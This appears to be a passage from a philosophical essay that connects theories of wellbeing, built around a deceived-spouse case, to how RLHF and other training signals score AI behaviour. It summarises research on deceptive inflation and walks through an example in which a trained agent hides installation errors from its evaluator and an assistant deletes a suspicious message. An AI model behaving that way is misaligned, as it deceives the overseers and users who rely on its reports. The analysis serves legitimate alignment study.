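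To test this, Lukas changes the story so that Parfit makes the stranger's recovery his mission. Parfit offers the man some encouraging words, then chokes to death while enrolling in medical school. Years later the stranger remembers the words, takes his medicine and recovers. Lukas doesn't see why anyone who thought the first recovery irrelevant to Parfit's wellbeing would think this one benefits him. But some readers will see a reason, because this time Parfit's own effort succeeded.

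The other answer is that Parfit never finds out. Forrester's *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* supports it with the case of an author who works on a manuscript for years and wants above all for people in his field to read it. He lives under a repressive regime, so a friend smuggles the manuscript abroad and publishes it there. Readers admire it, but he never learns of this. Forrester takes the author's desire to be about his own life, and still thinks that anyone who denies that Parfit benefits should also deny that the author is well off. (Overvold's stricter test would exclude the author's desire because a book can find readers after its author dies, which shows how hard it is to draw the boundary.) If Parfit later hears of the recovery, or the author hears of his success, each does seem better off, whatever the desire was about.

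Asking whether the author is well off may mislead us, because he could be badly off and still be better off than a second author, equally gloomy and ignorant, whose manuscript was burned by a border guard. Anyone who would rather be the first author, for their own sake, thinks that publication can benefit an author who doesn't know about it. The same comparison applies to a wife who wrongly suspects an affair and a wife who has discovered one.

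### Harm that nobody notices

The main argument against requiring that a satisfied desire be experienced is the case of the deceived spouse. Her husband's affair seems bad for her, although she never learns of it. Heathwood accepts that if she is harmed, the requirement is false and appealing to awareness cannot solve the problem of Parfit's stranger.

Lukas adds two cases from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. In one, someone spreads libel about a person among a group whose good opinion she wants, and she never finds out. Feinberg thinks the libel harms her because she has an interest in her reputation itself, as well as in avoiding hurt feelings and financial loss. In the other, Judy spends thirty years building an institution to advance her ideals. The institution collapses and she is disgraced a month before she dies, but her friends hide this from her. It is at least plausible that her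 life would have gone better for her if the institution had survived.

Lukas explains these cases with an unrestricted desire theory, in which every satisfied desire adds its intensity to the value of a life and every frustrated desire subtracts its intensity. He accepts that the stranger's recovery is good for Parfit. To make this easier to believe, he points out that each of us has perhaps millions or billions of desires over a lifetime, many of them very intense, so one mild wish about a stranger makes almost no difference to the total.

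But Lukas assumes the wish is mild, whereas Parfit said he *strongly* wanted the stranger to recover. On the unrestricted theory, a strong desire about a stranger counts as much as an equally strong desire about one's own marriage. Someone who cares intensely about thousands of distant people could then have a wonderful or dreadful life depending on how those people fare, without ever noticing a difference. Calling the benefit tiny doesn't resolve this case.

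### Believing is enough

Of the three scores, $b$ departs furthest from the standard theory. *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Heathwood 2005) defends subjective desire satisfactionism, the view that wellbeing consists in the perceived satisfaction of desire. A person benefits when she wants something and believes she has it, and she is worse off when she wants it and believes she lacks it. Parfit never forms a belief about whether the stranger recovered, so the stranger's fate doesn't affect his wellbeing. Nor does the number of atoms affect the wellbeing of anyone who has no belief about it.

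On this belief-only view, the deceived spouse is as well off as she would be in an honest marriage. Hedonists agree, and Heathwood welcomes the resemblance. Pleasures feel very different from one another, and he argues that they are all pleasures because we desire them. He gives a similar account of being pleased that something is true. On this account, for the wife to be pleased that her husband is faithful is just for her to want him to be faithful and believe that he is. If so, hedonism about this kind of pleasure is the same theory as the belief-only view, and Heathwood concludes that the best desire theory and the best form of hedonism are equivalent.

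The conclusion depends on his account of pleasure. Suppose a severely depressed woman wants a faithful husband and believes she has one, but takes no pleasure in it. If this is possible, $b$ does not measure her pleasure, and a hedonist and a belief-only theorist disagree about how well off she is.

Forrester objects that the belief-only view isn't really a desire theory, because on that view actually satisfying a desire makes no difference to wellbeing. Heathwood could answer that the label doesn't matter. A more serious objection is that if a person benefits only from believing that her desires are satisfied, she would do better to deceive herself whenever the belief is easier to acquire than the thing she wants. The view also implies that wrongly believing she has something is better for her than having it without believing so. Forrester calls the result ersatz wellbeing, which an experience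 machine could supply in any quantity.

A belief-only theorist can reply that people who try to satisfy their desires are not always trying to benefit themselves. A wife who hires a detective may want the truth even if it will make her life worse. This helps explain why she would refuse to deceive herself, but it doesn't apply to the choices of a friend who cares only about her good. If the friend could give her either a faithful husband or an unshakeable belief in one, just as easily, then on the belief-only view the friend would have no reason based on her wellbeing to choose the faithful husband.

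Lukas also objects that on this view the people who deceive Thomas Nagel's businessman have no reason to feel guilty, because they are not harming him. This objection is less convincing, because reading someone's diary can wrong her even if it never makes her life worse, and a husband's affair can wrong his wife in the same way. The belief-only theorist can still condemn the affair, but not on the grounds that it makes her worse off.

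### Having it and knowing it

Forrester thinks that a person benefits only if she has what she wants and is aware that she has it, which he calls the awareness requirement. The product $s\,b$ approximates this requirement but is slightly too broad, since it counts any true belief. If true belief were enough, a person could improve her life by persuading herself that all her desires were satisfied, because she would then begin to benefit from any that already were. Forrester thinks this is no better than other kinds of self-deception. He requires that her belief be connected to the fact in the way that makes it knowledge, and that the knowledge be conscious.

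Suppose the family assistant would reassure the wife in the same words whether or not her husband was faithful, and he happens to be faithful. If her belief rests only on these reassurances, then $s\,b$ is 1, but she would have believed the same thing if he had been cheating. On Forrester's view, she seems to gain nothing from his fidelity. A score that followed his view would have to depend on where her belief came from as well as whether it is true.

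Lukas argues that an awareness condition cannot explain what is wrong with the deceived businessman's life. The man cannot tell genuine love from a perfect imitation, so even if his family's love were genuine, he would not be aware of it, and it would do him no good. But this argument assumes that to be aware of love, a person must be able to rule out a perfect imitation. By that standard, hardly anyone would know that their family loves them. By ordinary standards, a wife can learn that her husband loves her from years of honest evidence, even though a good enough actor could have fooled her.

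Ordinary standards become harder to meet as good imitations become common. Forrester excludes "unsafe" beliefs, and philosophers usually call a belief unsafe if it could easily have been false. If messages are so simple to forge that the wife could easily have received a forgery, even a real message may not give her knowledge. Forgeries could then make women with honest husbands worse off, even if those women never receive one.

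One of Forrester's two further conditions is that the person must be aware of the thing under the same description under which she wants it. Lois Lane wants to kiss Superman but not Clark Kent, and when she kisses Superman she doesn't know that she has also kissed Clark Kent. True statements can mislead someone for the same reason. If a husband tells his wife that he had dinner with Anna on Thursday, and she doesn't know that Anna is his lover, she knows about the dinner but not about the infidelity.

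The desire, its satisfaction and the awareness must also occur at the same time. Forrester imagines that you want a friend to be promoted. She is, but she doesn't tell you, and you learn of it only after you have fallen out so badly that you no longer care. He thinks you never benefited from the promotion. Likewise, if a wife left her husband because she wrongly suspected him of infidelity, and learned the truth after she had stopped caring about him, she would never have benefited from his fidelity.

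Lukas thinks that such requirements leave out desires that obviously matter. Years after winning his school's ping-pong championship, he suspects that someone rigged it but hopes that it was fair. He thinks his life would be better if it had been. A desire theorist can try to include this case by saying that it is true *now* that the match was fair. The deceived spouse probably has many such desires, such as the desire that her husband meant what he said at their wedding.

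Veridical hedonists hold a view close to Forrester's. They think that only pleasure is good for a person, but that a pleasure counts only if what she is pleased about is really the case. They would also give the four marriages the score $s\,b$. Forrester, however, places the value in the whole made up of the wife's desire, her husband's fidelity and her awareness of it, rather than in her pleasure. Since he thinks that being aware of a satisfied desire always involves pleasure, an auditor who looks only at scores may be unable to tell the two views apart.

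### Wanting to know

Forrester has several arguments for making awareness a condition of benefit:

- Ann and Beth are twins with the same desires, and both want the town to refurbish its park. The work is under way, but only Ann is aware of it. She seems to be better off.
- Someone has misleading evidence that none of her desires are satisfied, when in fact they all are. She is miserable every day, and it would be strange to call her perfectly well off.
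- If awareness made no difference, a person should gladly accept a dollar to forget that all of her desires are satisfied.

These arguments share a weakness. Most people who want something also want to know that they have it, and most want to enjoy their lives. The miserable woman therefore cannot have *all* of her desires satisfied, and the person who takes the dollar loses something she wants. Xiang Yu has defended a desire theory of this kind, which needs no awareness requirement.

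To put the proposal in numbers, let $w$ be the strength of the wife's desire that her husband be faithful, and $m$ the strength of her desire to know that he is. As in Lukas's theory, a frustrated desire subtracts its strength from her wellbeing.

- If he is faithful and she knows it, she gets $w + m$.
- If he is faithful and she doesn't know it, she gets $w - m$.
- If he is unfaithful, she gets $-w - m$, because she cannot know something false.

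When $m$ is close to $w$, unknown fidelity is worth about zero, which would explain why a hidden benefit can seem like no benefit.

Forrester answers with two copies of Parfit who live in different worlds. Both want the number of atoms to be prime and want to know that it is. Neither knows anything about it, and it is prime only in the first world. The first Parfit gets $w - m$ and the second gets $-w - m$, so the first is better off by

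$$(w - m) - (-w - m) = 2w$$

The desire to know cancels out, so making it stronger cannot remove the difference. This is a good answer to anyone who is sure that the two Parfits are equally well off. But Lukas, who accepts that the number of atoms matters to people who care about it, has no reason to be persuaded by it.

Forrester also presents a dilemma about whether every desire necessarily comes with a desire to know that it is satisfied. If it does, the desire to know comes with another desire to know, and so on without end, and most of a person's wellbeing would depend on what she knows about her own mind. If it doesn't, there can be creatures without these extra desires. Suppose a dog wants its owner to be home, and she is, but she is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it cannot want to know that she is home. Forrester thinks it is clear that the dog is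 better off only once it finds her. The example is less clear if the dog wants her company, since it doesn't have that while she hides.

The comparison changes if the deceived spouse's extra desire is to know *whether* her husband is faithful, rather than to know *that* he is. Discovering an affair then satisfies this desire, so the discovered affair scores $-w + m$ while the deception still scores $-w - m$. Before we count her pain, she is better off by $2m$ if she finds out. In the four marriages, a desire theory that includes this wish gives weight to both fidelity and knowledge, so it can be hard to distinguish from an objective list that contains the same two goods.

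### Hidden harm and hidden benefit compared

The table applies each view to the deceived wife, the falsely suspicious wife and Parfit.

| View | Does a secret affair leave the wife worse off than an honest marriage? | Does fidelity benefit a wife who wrongly suspects her husband? | Does the stranger's unknown recovery benefit Parfit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted desire theory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
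| Own-life desire theory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Belief-only view | No | No | No |
| Awareness requirement | Yes | No | No |
| Sumner's authentic happiness | Yes, if the truth would undermine her happiness | No | No |

Many people want to answer yes about the affair and no about the stranger. The own-life view, the awareness requirement and, for most wives, Sumner's theory all give these two answers, so the most famous examples cannot show which is right. The examples also differ in more than one way. The wife's marriage is central to her life, whereas Parfit met the stranger once. If the stranger had died without Parfit hearing of it, few people would think Parfit was worse off. People may therefore answer as they do because the stranger is unimportant to Parfit's life, not because one case involves a harm and the other a benefit.

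The middle column is more useful, because the marriage is as central there as in the first. Anyone who thinks the suspicious wife benefits from her spouse's fidelity has a reason to prefer the own-life view, while anyone who thinks she doesn't has a reason to accept an awareness requirement. Whether she benefits is harder to judge than whether the deceived spouse is badly off, and confident answers are probably less common.

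In the awareness row, a secret affair can leave the wife worse off even though only what she is aware of counts. The affair itself does not count against her, but she loses a good that she would have had in an honest marriage, which is fidelity she knows about. This reasoning fits a view that Hawkins calls the conditional value thesis, on which facts about the world are good or bad for a person in themselves, but only if that person knows about them. Hawkins does not defend the view, and mentions it to show that someone can reject experientialism and keep the experience requirement.

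This works only if the requirement is about which facts can count for or against a person. A stricter requirement would be that no fact can make *any* difference to how well off she is without entering her experience. Two lives with the same experiences would then always be equally good, which is experientialism again. Of the three scores, only $b$ meets the stricter requirement. The product $s\,b$ doesn't, because it falls from 1 to 0 when the husband starts an affair, even if his wife's experience stays the same.

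### What a designer accepts with each score

A designer who chooses $s$ accepts that a system can benefit people without their knowing. The system needs evidence about the husband's conduct that the wife may not have, so it cannot determine $s$ from her satisfaction with her marriage. If he is faithful but she suspects him, $s$ is already 1, and clearing up her suspicion would add nothing unless the designer gave separate weight to her wish to know or to her happiness. The designer also has to limit which desires count. Otherwise an assistant could spend Parfit's money on the stranger's treatment without telling him and record this as a benefit to Parfit.

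The score $b$ is much easier to measure, because it depends only on what the wife believes. Feedback from an evaluator who sees only what she sees will tend to produce a similar score. But a designer who adopts $b$ as an account of wellbeing accepts that an affair does the wife no harm until she finds out. Finding out lowers her score from 1 to 0, so on this account a friend who tells her the truth makes her worse off.

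If the score is $s\,b$, fidelity and belief each add value only when the other is present. Making the husband faithful adds $b$ to the score, which is zero if his wife will never believe it. Convincing her that he is faithful adds $s$, which is zero if he is not. The score therefore gives a system a reason to reassure her only when the reassurance is true.

However, the product does not help the designer decide whether to tell the wife about a real affair, because it is 0 whether or not she knows. Forrester states his condition only for benefits, so the designer has to decide separately when a frustrated desire counts against someone. Suppose a frustrated desire subtracts a point. If it does so only once the wife knows about the affair, telling her lowers her score from 0 to −1. If it does so whether or not she knows, her score is already −1, and telling her does not lower it.

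## Finding which theory a training signal selects

Developers rarely choose among $s$, $b$ and $s\,b$ as such. They choose a source of feedback, and that choice does much to decide which score the system learns. An auditor can therefore find out a good deal before she runs the system, by asking three questions about its training signal:

- What may the reward depend on? A reward model calculates its number from some input, such as a camera image, a transcript or a full description of the state. Two lives that give it the same input get the same number.
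- What did the evaluator see? Even a reward model that takes in the whole state can learn to ignore a fact if nobody who gave feedback could see it.
- When did the developers ask her? A wife might rate her marriage highly on an ordinary evening and very differently the day after she finds a hotel receipt.

Sometimes a reward model's input determines which theory the training signal selects. The honest life $T$ and the deceived life $F$ feel the same to the wife at every moment, so if a reward model receives only what she perceives, then $r(T) = r(F)$. This holds even if its evaluators are all convinced desire theorists and supply millions of comparisons.

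The table applies the questions to five kinds of signal. The last column gives the theory closest to each signal, though none of the matches is exact.

| Signal | What the reward can depend on | What the evaluator saw | When she judged | Nearest theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured mood | The wife's face or voice | Nothing, since there is no evaluator | No judgement, only continuous measurement | Hedonism |
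| Ratings and comparisons | The record of what the system did | The part of the record that reached her | Straight afterwards | Belief-only desire view |
| Choices and demonstrations | States of the world | Whatever she knew when she acted | While acting | Desire satisfaction |
| Judgements after the consequences | The record and what followed | The consequences that reached her | Days or years later | Informed desire, or Sumner's authentic happiness |
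| Written principles and rubrics | Whatever the grader reads | The same | When the authors wrote the principles, and again at grading | Objective list |

### Measured mood

Suppose the family assistant has a camera in the kitchen and receives reward whenever the wife looks happy. Her expression depends on what she believes about her marriage, so in the four marriages the reward is roughly $b$, the score hedonism gives. What her husband does on Thursday evenings affects the reward only if it changes her expression.

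A system that learns from measured mood can fail even by hedonist standards, though, because hedonists value pleasure and a smile is only a sign of it. A wife who smiles politely through a dinner she hates would score well, and one who is absorbed in a novel might score badly. Hedonists also count the pleasure in her whole life, while the camera covers only the hours she spends in front of it. If the assistant cheered her up every evening but made her miserable at work, it would score well even if her life contained less pleasure overall.

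A system isn't hedonist just because its training signal is called a "reward". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that AI researchers use the word for the intrinsic desirability of a state, for a biological signal that promotes learning, and for a number that marks out a goal. An auditor can learn what a particular reward measures only from the input and the feedback.

### What comparisons teach a system

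Ratings and comparisons of a system's output are a more common signal. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically what RLHF learns from them when the evaluator sees only part of what happened.

They begin with an evaluator who cares about the facts. Let $\vec{s}$ be a sequence of states, and let $G(\vec{s})$ be its true return, the total value it has by her standards. She doesn't see $\vec{s}$. She sees a sequence of observations $\vec{o}$ and forms a belief $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$, which gives a probability to each sequence of states that might lie behind them. She then judges what she sees by its expected return:

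$$(\mathbf{B}G)(\vec{o}) = \sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s})$$

When she compares two options, her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with these expected returns as the scores. (Lang and colleagues also include a factor for how consistently she picks the option she rates higher.) Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything, and looks for a score on the actual sequences that would explain them. Each choice probability in the formula corresponds to exactly one difference between two scores. With unlimited comparisons, only one score fits, apart from an added constant:

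$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = (\mathbf{B}G)(\vec{O}(\vec{s}))$$

Here $\vec{O}(\vec{s})$ is what the evaluator observes when $\vec{s}$ happens, and the result assumes that the same states always produce the same observations. $G_{\text{obs}}$ measures how good a sequence looks to her. Reinforcement learning favours the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}$, but she would want the one with the highest average $G$, written $J$.

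Now let the evaluator be a contractor who cares only whether the husband is faithful, so that $G(T) = 1$ and $G(F) = 0$. In both lives she reads the same calendar entry, "late meeting", and the same affectionate messages. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that a husband with such a record is faithful. Then

$$G_{\text{obs}}(T) = G_{\text{obs}}(F) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$$

She values only her husband's fidelity, but the reward model that developers fit to her choices gives no credit for it beyond her belief that he is faithful. If the assistant deleted a suspicious message and her estimate that he was faithful rose to 95%, the score would rise to 0.95, even though he was still unfaithful.

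This matches the belief-only desire view. The contractor doesn't hold that view, and would lower her rating if she learned of the affair. But until then she can only rate what she believes, and standard RLHF treats her ratings as ratings of the facts.

Holding an objective-list theory would make little difference. With the illustrative weights from the four marriages, she values $T$ at 1 and $F$ at 0.5, so she would score both lives 0.95.

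Unlike the belief-only view, on which the wife's wellbeing depends on what she believes, $G_{\text{obs}}$ depends on what the evaluator believes. The two coincide if the wife rates the assistant herself. But if the contractor can also read the husband's messages to his lover, the contractor gives $F$ a low score even though the wife suspects nothing. On this pair of lives, the reward model then behaves like a desire theory or an objective list. Developers can therefore change which theory a system's score resembles just by changing what its evaluators see.

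Once evaluators do see the affair, their disagreements about wellbeing start to matter. Suppose 60% of the contractors are hedonists who pick between $T$ and $F$ at random, and the other 40% always pick $T$. $T$ then wins 70% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a gap of

$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The gap would be the same if every contractor cared slightly about fidelity and picked $T$ 70% of the time. So an auditor cannot tell from a small gap whether a few people care a lot or many people care a little.

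### Looking better and being better

To describe what goes wrong when a policy maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$, Lang and colleagues define two errors. The overestimation error of a sequence is $G_{\text{obs}} - G$ when that is positive, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is $G - G_{\text{obs}}$ when that is positive, and zero otherwise. Write $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$ for their averages over everything that happens under a policy $\pi$. Compared with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a policy can then show either or both of two faults:

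- *Deceptive inflation* means that the evaluator overestimates it more and that it looks better to her: $\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$.
- *Overjustification* means that the evaluator underestimates it less but that it is actually worse: $\bar{E}^-(\pi) < \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

The family assistant would show deceptive inflation if it hid evidence of an affair. It would show overjustification if it made a faithful husband send a photograph of his desk every hour. The photographs would correct the evaluator's suspicions but do some harm to the marriage. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving to her adviser how much she has done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

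The paper's main theorem again assumes that the same states always produce the same observations. If a policy $\pi^*$ is truly best but does not look best, and another policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ looks best but is not truly best, then $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with $\pi^*$.

The reason is short. For any policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

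Since $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ looks better than $\pi^*$ but is worse, the left side is larger for $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$, so the right side must be too. That can happen only if the evaluator overestimates $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ more than $\pi^*$ or underestimates it less. The first case is deceptive inflation, because $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ also looks better, and the second is overjustification, because it is also worse.

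Neither definition involves intentions, so a system can show deceptive inflation without representing the evaluator's beliefs, simply because training kept whatever scored well. The result also covers direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on people's choices without building a separate reward model.

The theorem doesn't show that RLHF always goes wrong, since it doesn't apply when the best policies are also the ones that look best to the evaluator. It also doesn't apply if she knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly, because her mistakes then cancel out on average and $J_{\text{obs}} = J$. Lang and colleagues consider this second condition unrealistic, and her knowledge would also have to stay accurate as training changed the system. In one of their examples, the evaluator overestimates an optimal policy, so overestimation alone doesn't prove that a policy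 is bad.

One of their simplifications probably makes the problem look smaller than it is. In their model, what the evaluator observes depends only on the state of the world. They set aside systems that tell people how things turned out, such as one that manages someone's assets and falsely assures her that they are growing. The family assistant writes to the wife every day, so it can change her beliefs more directly than the agents in their theorem can.

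### The hidden error

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that installs software. It first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. A successful installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also try the installation with error messages switched off, which keeps a failure out of the log. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so each one subtracts a further $r$ points.

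Let $r = 1$, and suppose the installation succeeds half the time. The evaluator reads only the log. When it reports the drivers and says nothing about CUDA, she thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or that it hid a failure, for a total of $-5$. On average the silent log looks worth $-2$ to her. A failure that she can see is worth $-4$. The three options therefore compare as follows:

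| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. Its true value is 3.0, and the evaluator overestimates it by 1.5, so this is deceptive inflation.

A more suspicious evaluator would have prevented this, but she would need to be very suspicious. Let $p_{\text{hide}}$ be the probability she gives to a hidden failure when the log is silent. A hidden failure then looks worth $1 - p_{\text{hide}}(5 + r)$, which beats the $-4$ of a visible failure as long as

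$$p_{\text{hide}} < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

With $r = 1$ the threshold is 5/6. The evaluator has to put the chance of concealment above 83% before honesty pays.

An evaluator's suspicion can also do damage. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so that the agent should stop after the drivers and collect its 1 point, and $p_{\text{hide}}$ is 0.9. The evaluator then values stopping at $1 - 0.9 \times 6 = -4.4$ and trying openly at its true value of $-2.5$. RLHF selects the open attempt, which will probably fail, because its log shows that the agent isn't hiding anything, and this is an example of overjustification. An evaluator who took every quiet evening as a sign of an affair could push the family assistant towards those hourly photographs in the same way.

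### Allowing for what the evaluator believed

Could developers repair the score by working out what the evaluator believed when she made each choice? Call the value she gives to an honest marriage $x$ and the value she gives to a deceived one $y$. If she is 90% confident that the husband is faithful, her rating reflects

$$0.9\,x + 0.1\,y$$

A result of 0.9 fits $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, but it also fits $x = y = 0.9$, which would mean that fidelity doesn't matter to her. Even perfect knowledge of her beliefs cannot decide between these if every record leaves her with the same 90%. But suppose another record contains a hotel receipt, and her confidence falls to 20%. The difference between her two ratings is then

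$$(0.9 - 0.2)(x - y) = 0.7\,(x - y)$$

If her choices show a difference of 0.7, then $x - y = 1$, and a developer who knows both percentages can work out the value she places on fidelity. If the reward model has some evidence of what the husband actually does, it can then apply that value to his behavior.

Lang and colleagues prove more generally that her choices determine $G$ up to a constant and an "ambiguity", the set of changes to $G$ that would leave all her expected returns the same. If there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about her beliefs lead to only small mistakes in the recovered score. Otherwise, the correction can make the resulting policy worse. In one of their examples, some scores that fit her choices perfectly lead to worse policies than maximizing how good things look.

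They tested the correction on a simulated evaluator. The tests used the CUDA task and a similar one, in which the agent installs a package called NumPy and can either leave a success unrecorded or produce a long report that the evaluator would rather not read. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in any of the four settings, while the version that took her beliefs into account found it in three:

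| Task and the evaluator's belief | Standard RLHF | With her beliefs taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% likely to succeed; a silent log means a hidden failure with probability 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% likely to succeed; a silent log means a hidden failure with probability 0.9 | Tries openly | Stops, which is best |
| NumPy, 50% likely to succeed; a silent log means a quiet success with probability 0.9 | Stops and lets her assume success | Installs quietly, which is best |
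| NumPy, 50% likely to succeed; a silent log means a quiet success with probability 0.1 | Installs with the long report | Installs quietly, which is best |

The correction failed in the first setting because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The evaluator's choices determine only an average value for the two kinds of success, so a score that greatly overvalues success with errors switched off still fits them. The same ambiguity exists in the second setting, where Lang and colleagues attribute the good result to luck. The theory therefore explains success in two of the four settings. The simulated evaluator also followed the assumed formula exactly, and the program knew her beliefs exactly, neither of which would be true with a real person.

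Nobody could write down a contractor's probability for every possible history of a marriage, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead use her beliefs about features, such as how faithful the husband is or how happy the wife is. In their model, a life's true score is a weighted sum of its actual features, and the contractor's feedback is a sum, with the same weights, of the features she believes it has. Developers would infer the weights from her feedback and the believed features, then apply them to the actual features.

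This is certain to work if her beliefs about the records vary enough that developers can write every combination of features that could really occur as a weighted combination of the feature beliefs she forms. If she always assumes that a happy wife has a faithful husband and an unhappy wife doesn't, developers can learn only the total weight on the two features from her feedback. The same problem arose when wives in every comparison were right about their husbands, but here the evaluator's assumptions tie the two features together.

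Lang and Forré also show that developers need not know her features exactly, as long as their model can represent every score and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and they call the proposal preliminary. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) instead models the problem as a game between an agent and a monitor who sees only part of what the agent does.

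### Choices and demonstrations

When inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward over states of the world, the reward can score $T$ higher than $F$, because the husband's conduct is part of the state. If a wife turns down a job abroad to protect her marriage, or asks her husband directly where he was, her choice is evidence that she wants a faithful husband, and the learner can score the world by whether she has one. Scoring the world this way is close to desire-satisfaction theory and to the score $s$.

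But people act on what they believe, so an auditor still has to ask what the wife knew. Suppose she values an honest marriage at 10, living alone at 4 and a deceived marriage at 0. Her husband is deceiving her, but she thinks he is faithful, so she stays. If the learner's data include the affair and it assumes she knows about it, it will infer that she prefers a deceived marriage to living alone, the reverse of her actual preference. Here a reward over states does worse than one over appearances, because the learner interprets her staying as a choice to accept the deception.

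Developers can try to infer what a person would choose if she were better informed, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* considers a partial solution. The learned score would then be closer to the version of desire theory that counts only informed desires. But the learner would need a model of her beliefs, as it does when it learns from comparisons.

Even a fully informed choice is imperfect evidence of desire. People choose out of habit and make systematic mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that behaviour alone cannot rule out absurd explanations, such as that a person is trying to frustrate her own desires. Favouring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. A learner needs assumptions about how people fall short of rationality, and these affect which desires it infers.

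The standard form of reward also has trouble with fidelity. It adds up a separate score for each moment, so it cannot easily express the desire that someone keep a promise. Suppose the husband is at home one evening after ending an affair that his wife never discovered. Each moment of the evening could be just like one in a faithful marriage. To tell them apart, the developers would have to include a record of the past in each state. Otherwise the system could learn that the wife wants her husband at home, when she wants him to have kept his word.

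### Judgements after the consequences

An evaluator who waits can judge what happened instead of what she expects to happen. *RLHS* (2025) studies people who mispredict the results of acting on a system's advice. A wife might give a high rating to a suggestion that she confront her husband in front of his parents, and a much lower one after trying it. *RLHS* distinguishes this problem from the one Lang and colleagues modeled, in which an evaluator misjudges what the system did because she cannot see all of it.

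If she knows all the relevant facts by the time she judges, her verdict is close to what an informed-desire theory or Sumner's authentic happiness would ask for. But the deceived spouse never finds out. She could wait forty years and still rate her marriage as a happy and faithful one, so her later ratings would only give the score $b$ again. Waiting corrects a mistake only if the facts eventually reach her. (Whether developers should use such judgements as a remedy is a separate question.)

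The likeness also fails when her later verdicts disagree. Suppose the wife discovers the affair. She might call the marriage worthless the next morning, and five years later say she is glad of it because of the children. She knows the same facts both times. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that what people say about an experience varies with when someone asks them, and that people adapt their preferences to what they think they can get. A woman who has stopped hoping for a faithful husband may honestly report that she no longer minds. The developers' choice of when to ask therefore determines which of these attitudes the system will serve.

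### Written principles and rubrics

Some developers write down how a system should behave, then have people or other models judge whether it complied. This resembles an objective list because the developers decide what counts as good, whether or not a particular user wants it. A rubric that gives points for accurate information and for encouraging contact with friends would favour knowledge and friendship even for a user who cared about neither.

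In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles, and the developers then train it on the revisions. A written document can also guide human evaluators. Lang and colleagues mention constitutions and model specifications as a reason for treating evaluators as one person with one set of values. But a shared document only makes evaluators agree on what to look for, and doesn't let them see more of what happened. If a rubric gives ten points for a faithful husband and the grader reads only the calendar, the system learns to make the calendar look right.

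The principles that developers publish also leave the theory of wellbeing open. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave, and commits it to putting the user's benefit ahead of revenue or time on the site that does the user no good. This rules out the crude view that people must benefit from a product if they keep using it. When it announced an earlier version, OpenAI wrote that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. The February 2025 version also allows an assistant to push back politely when a request conflicts with the user's best interests.

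A hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist could all accept these statements and still disagree about the deceived spouse. Suppose she asks the assistant whether her husband's late meetings look suspicious, and it has seen the hotel receipt. If its aim is to help her make her own decision, it should probably tell her about the receipt, but if its aim is to benefit her and benefit means pleasure, it may do better to reassure her. To apply the text to her case, a grader would have to supply a theory of her interests.

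Many written principles are about how the model should behave rather than what is good for the user. For example, OpenAI tests whether models follow its Model Spec. In one test case, the developer has instructed the model to answer every message with a single haiku, and the user asks for three romantic haikus to choose from for their partner. The rubric requires an answer with exactly one haiku. That may be the right rule for a model that serves developers as well as users, but it gives the user less than they asked for. A higher score here means that the model behaved better, not that the user got a better outcome.

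### Whether a learned reward is about wellbeing at all

Someone could object that all signals of this kind measure conduct, and that it is a mistake to look for a theory of wellbeing in them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* supports the objection with examples of what developers ask annotators to judge, such as how well a robot achieves its goal or how well a response follows the instructions. The paper calls these judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind". They are not about what is good overall or good for the user as a whole, and they usually aren't the annotators' own preferences as users. A contractor who calls a forged love letter well written has not said whether receiving it would be good for the wife.

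The objection is right about what the contractor meant, and it limits what an auditor can conclude. A gap between $T$ and $F$ may reflect only a dislike of lying, and equal scores may mean only that nobody asked about the difference. In either case, the auditor would not have learned what the developers or evaluators think makes a life go well.

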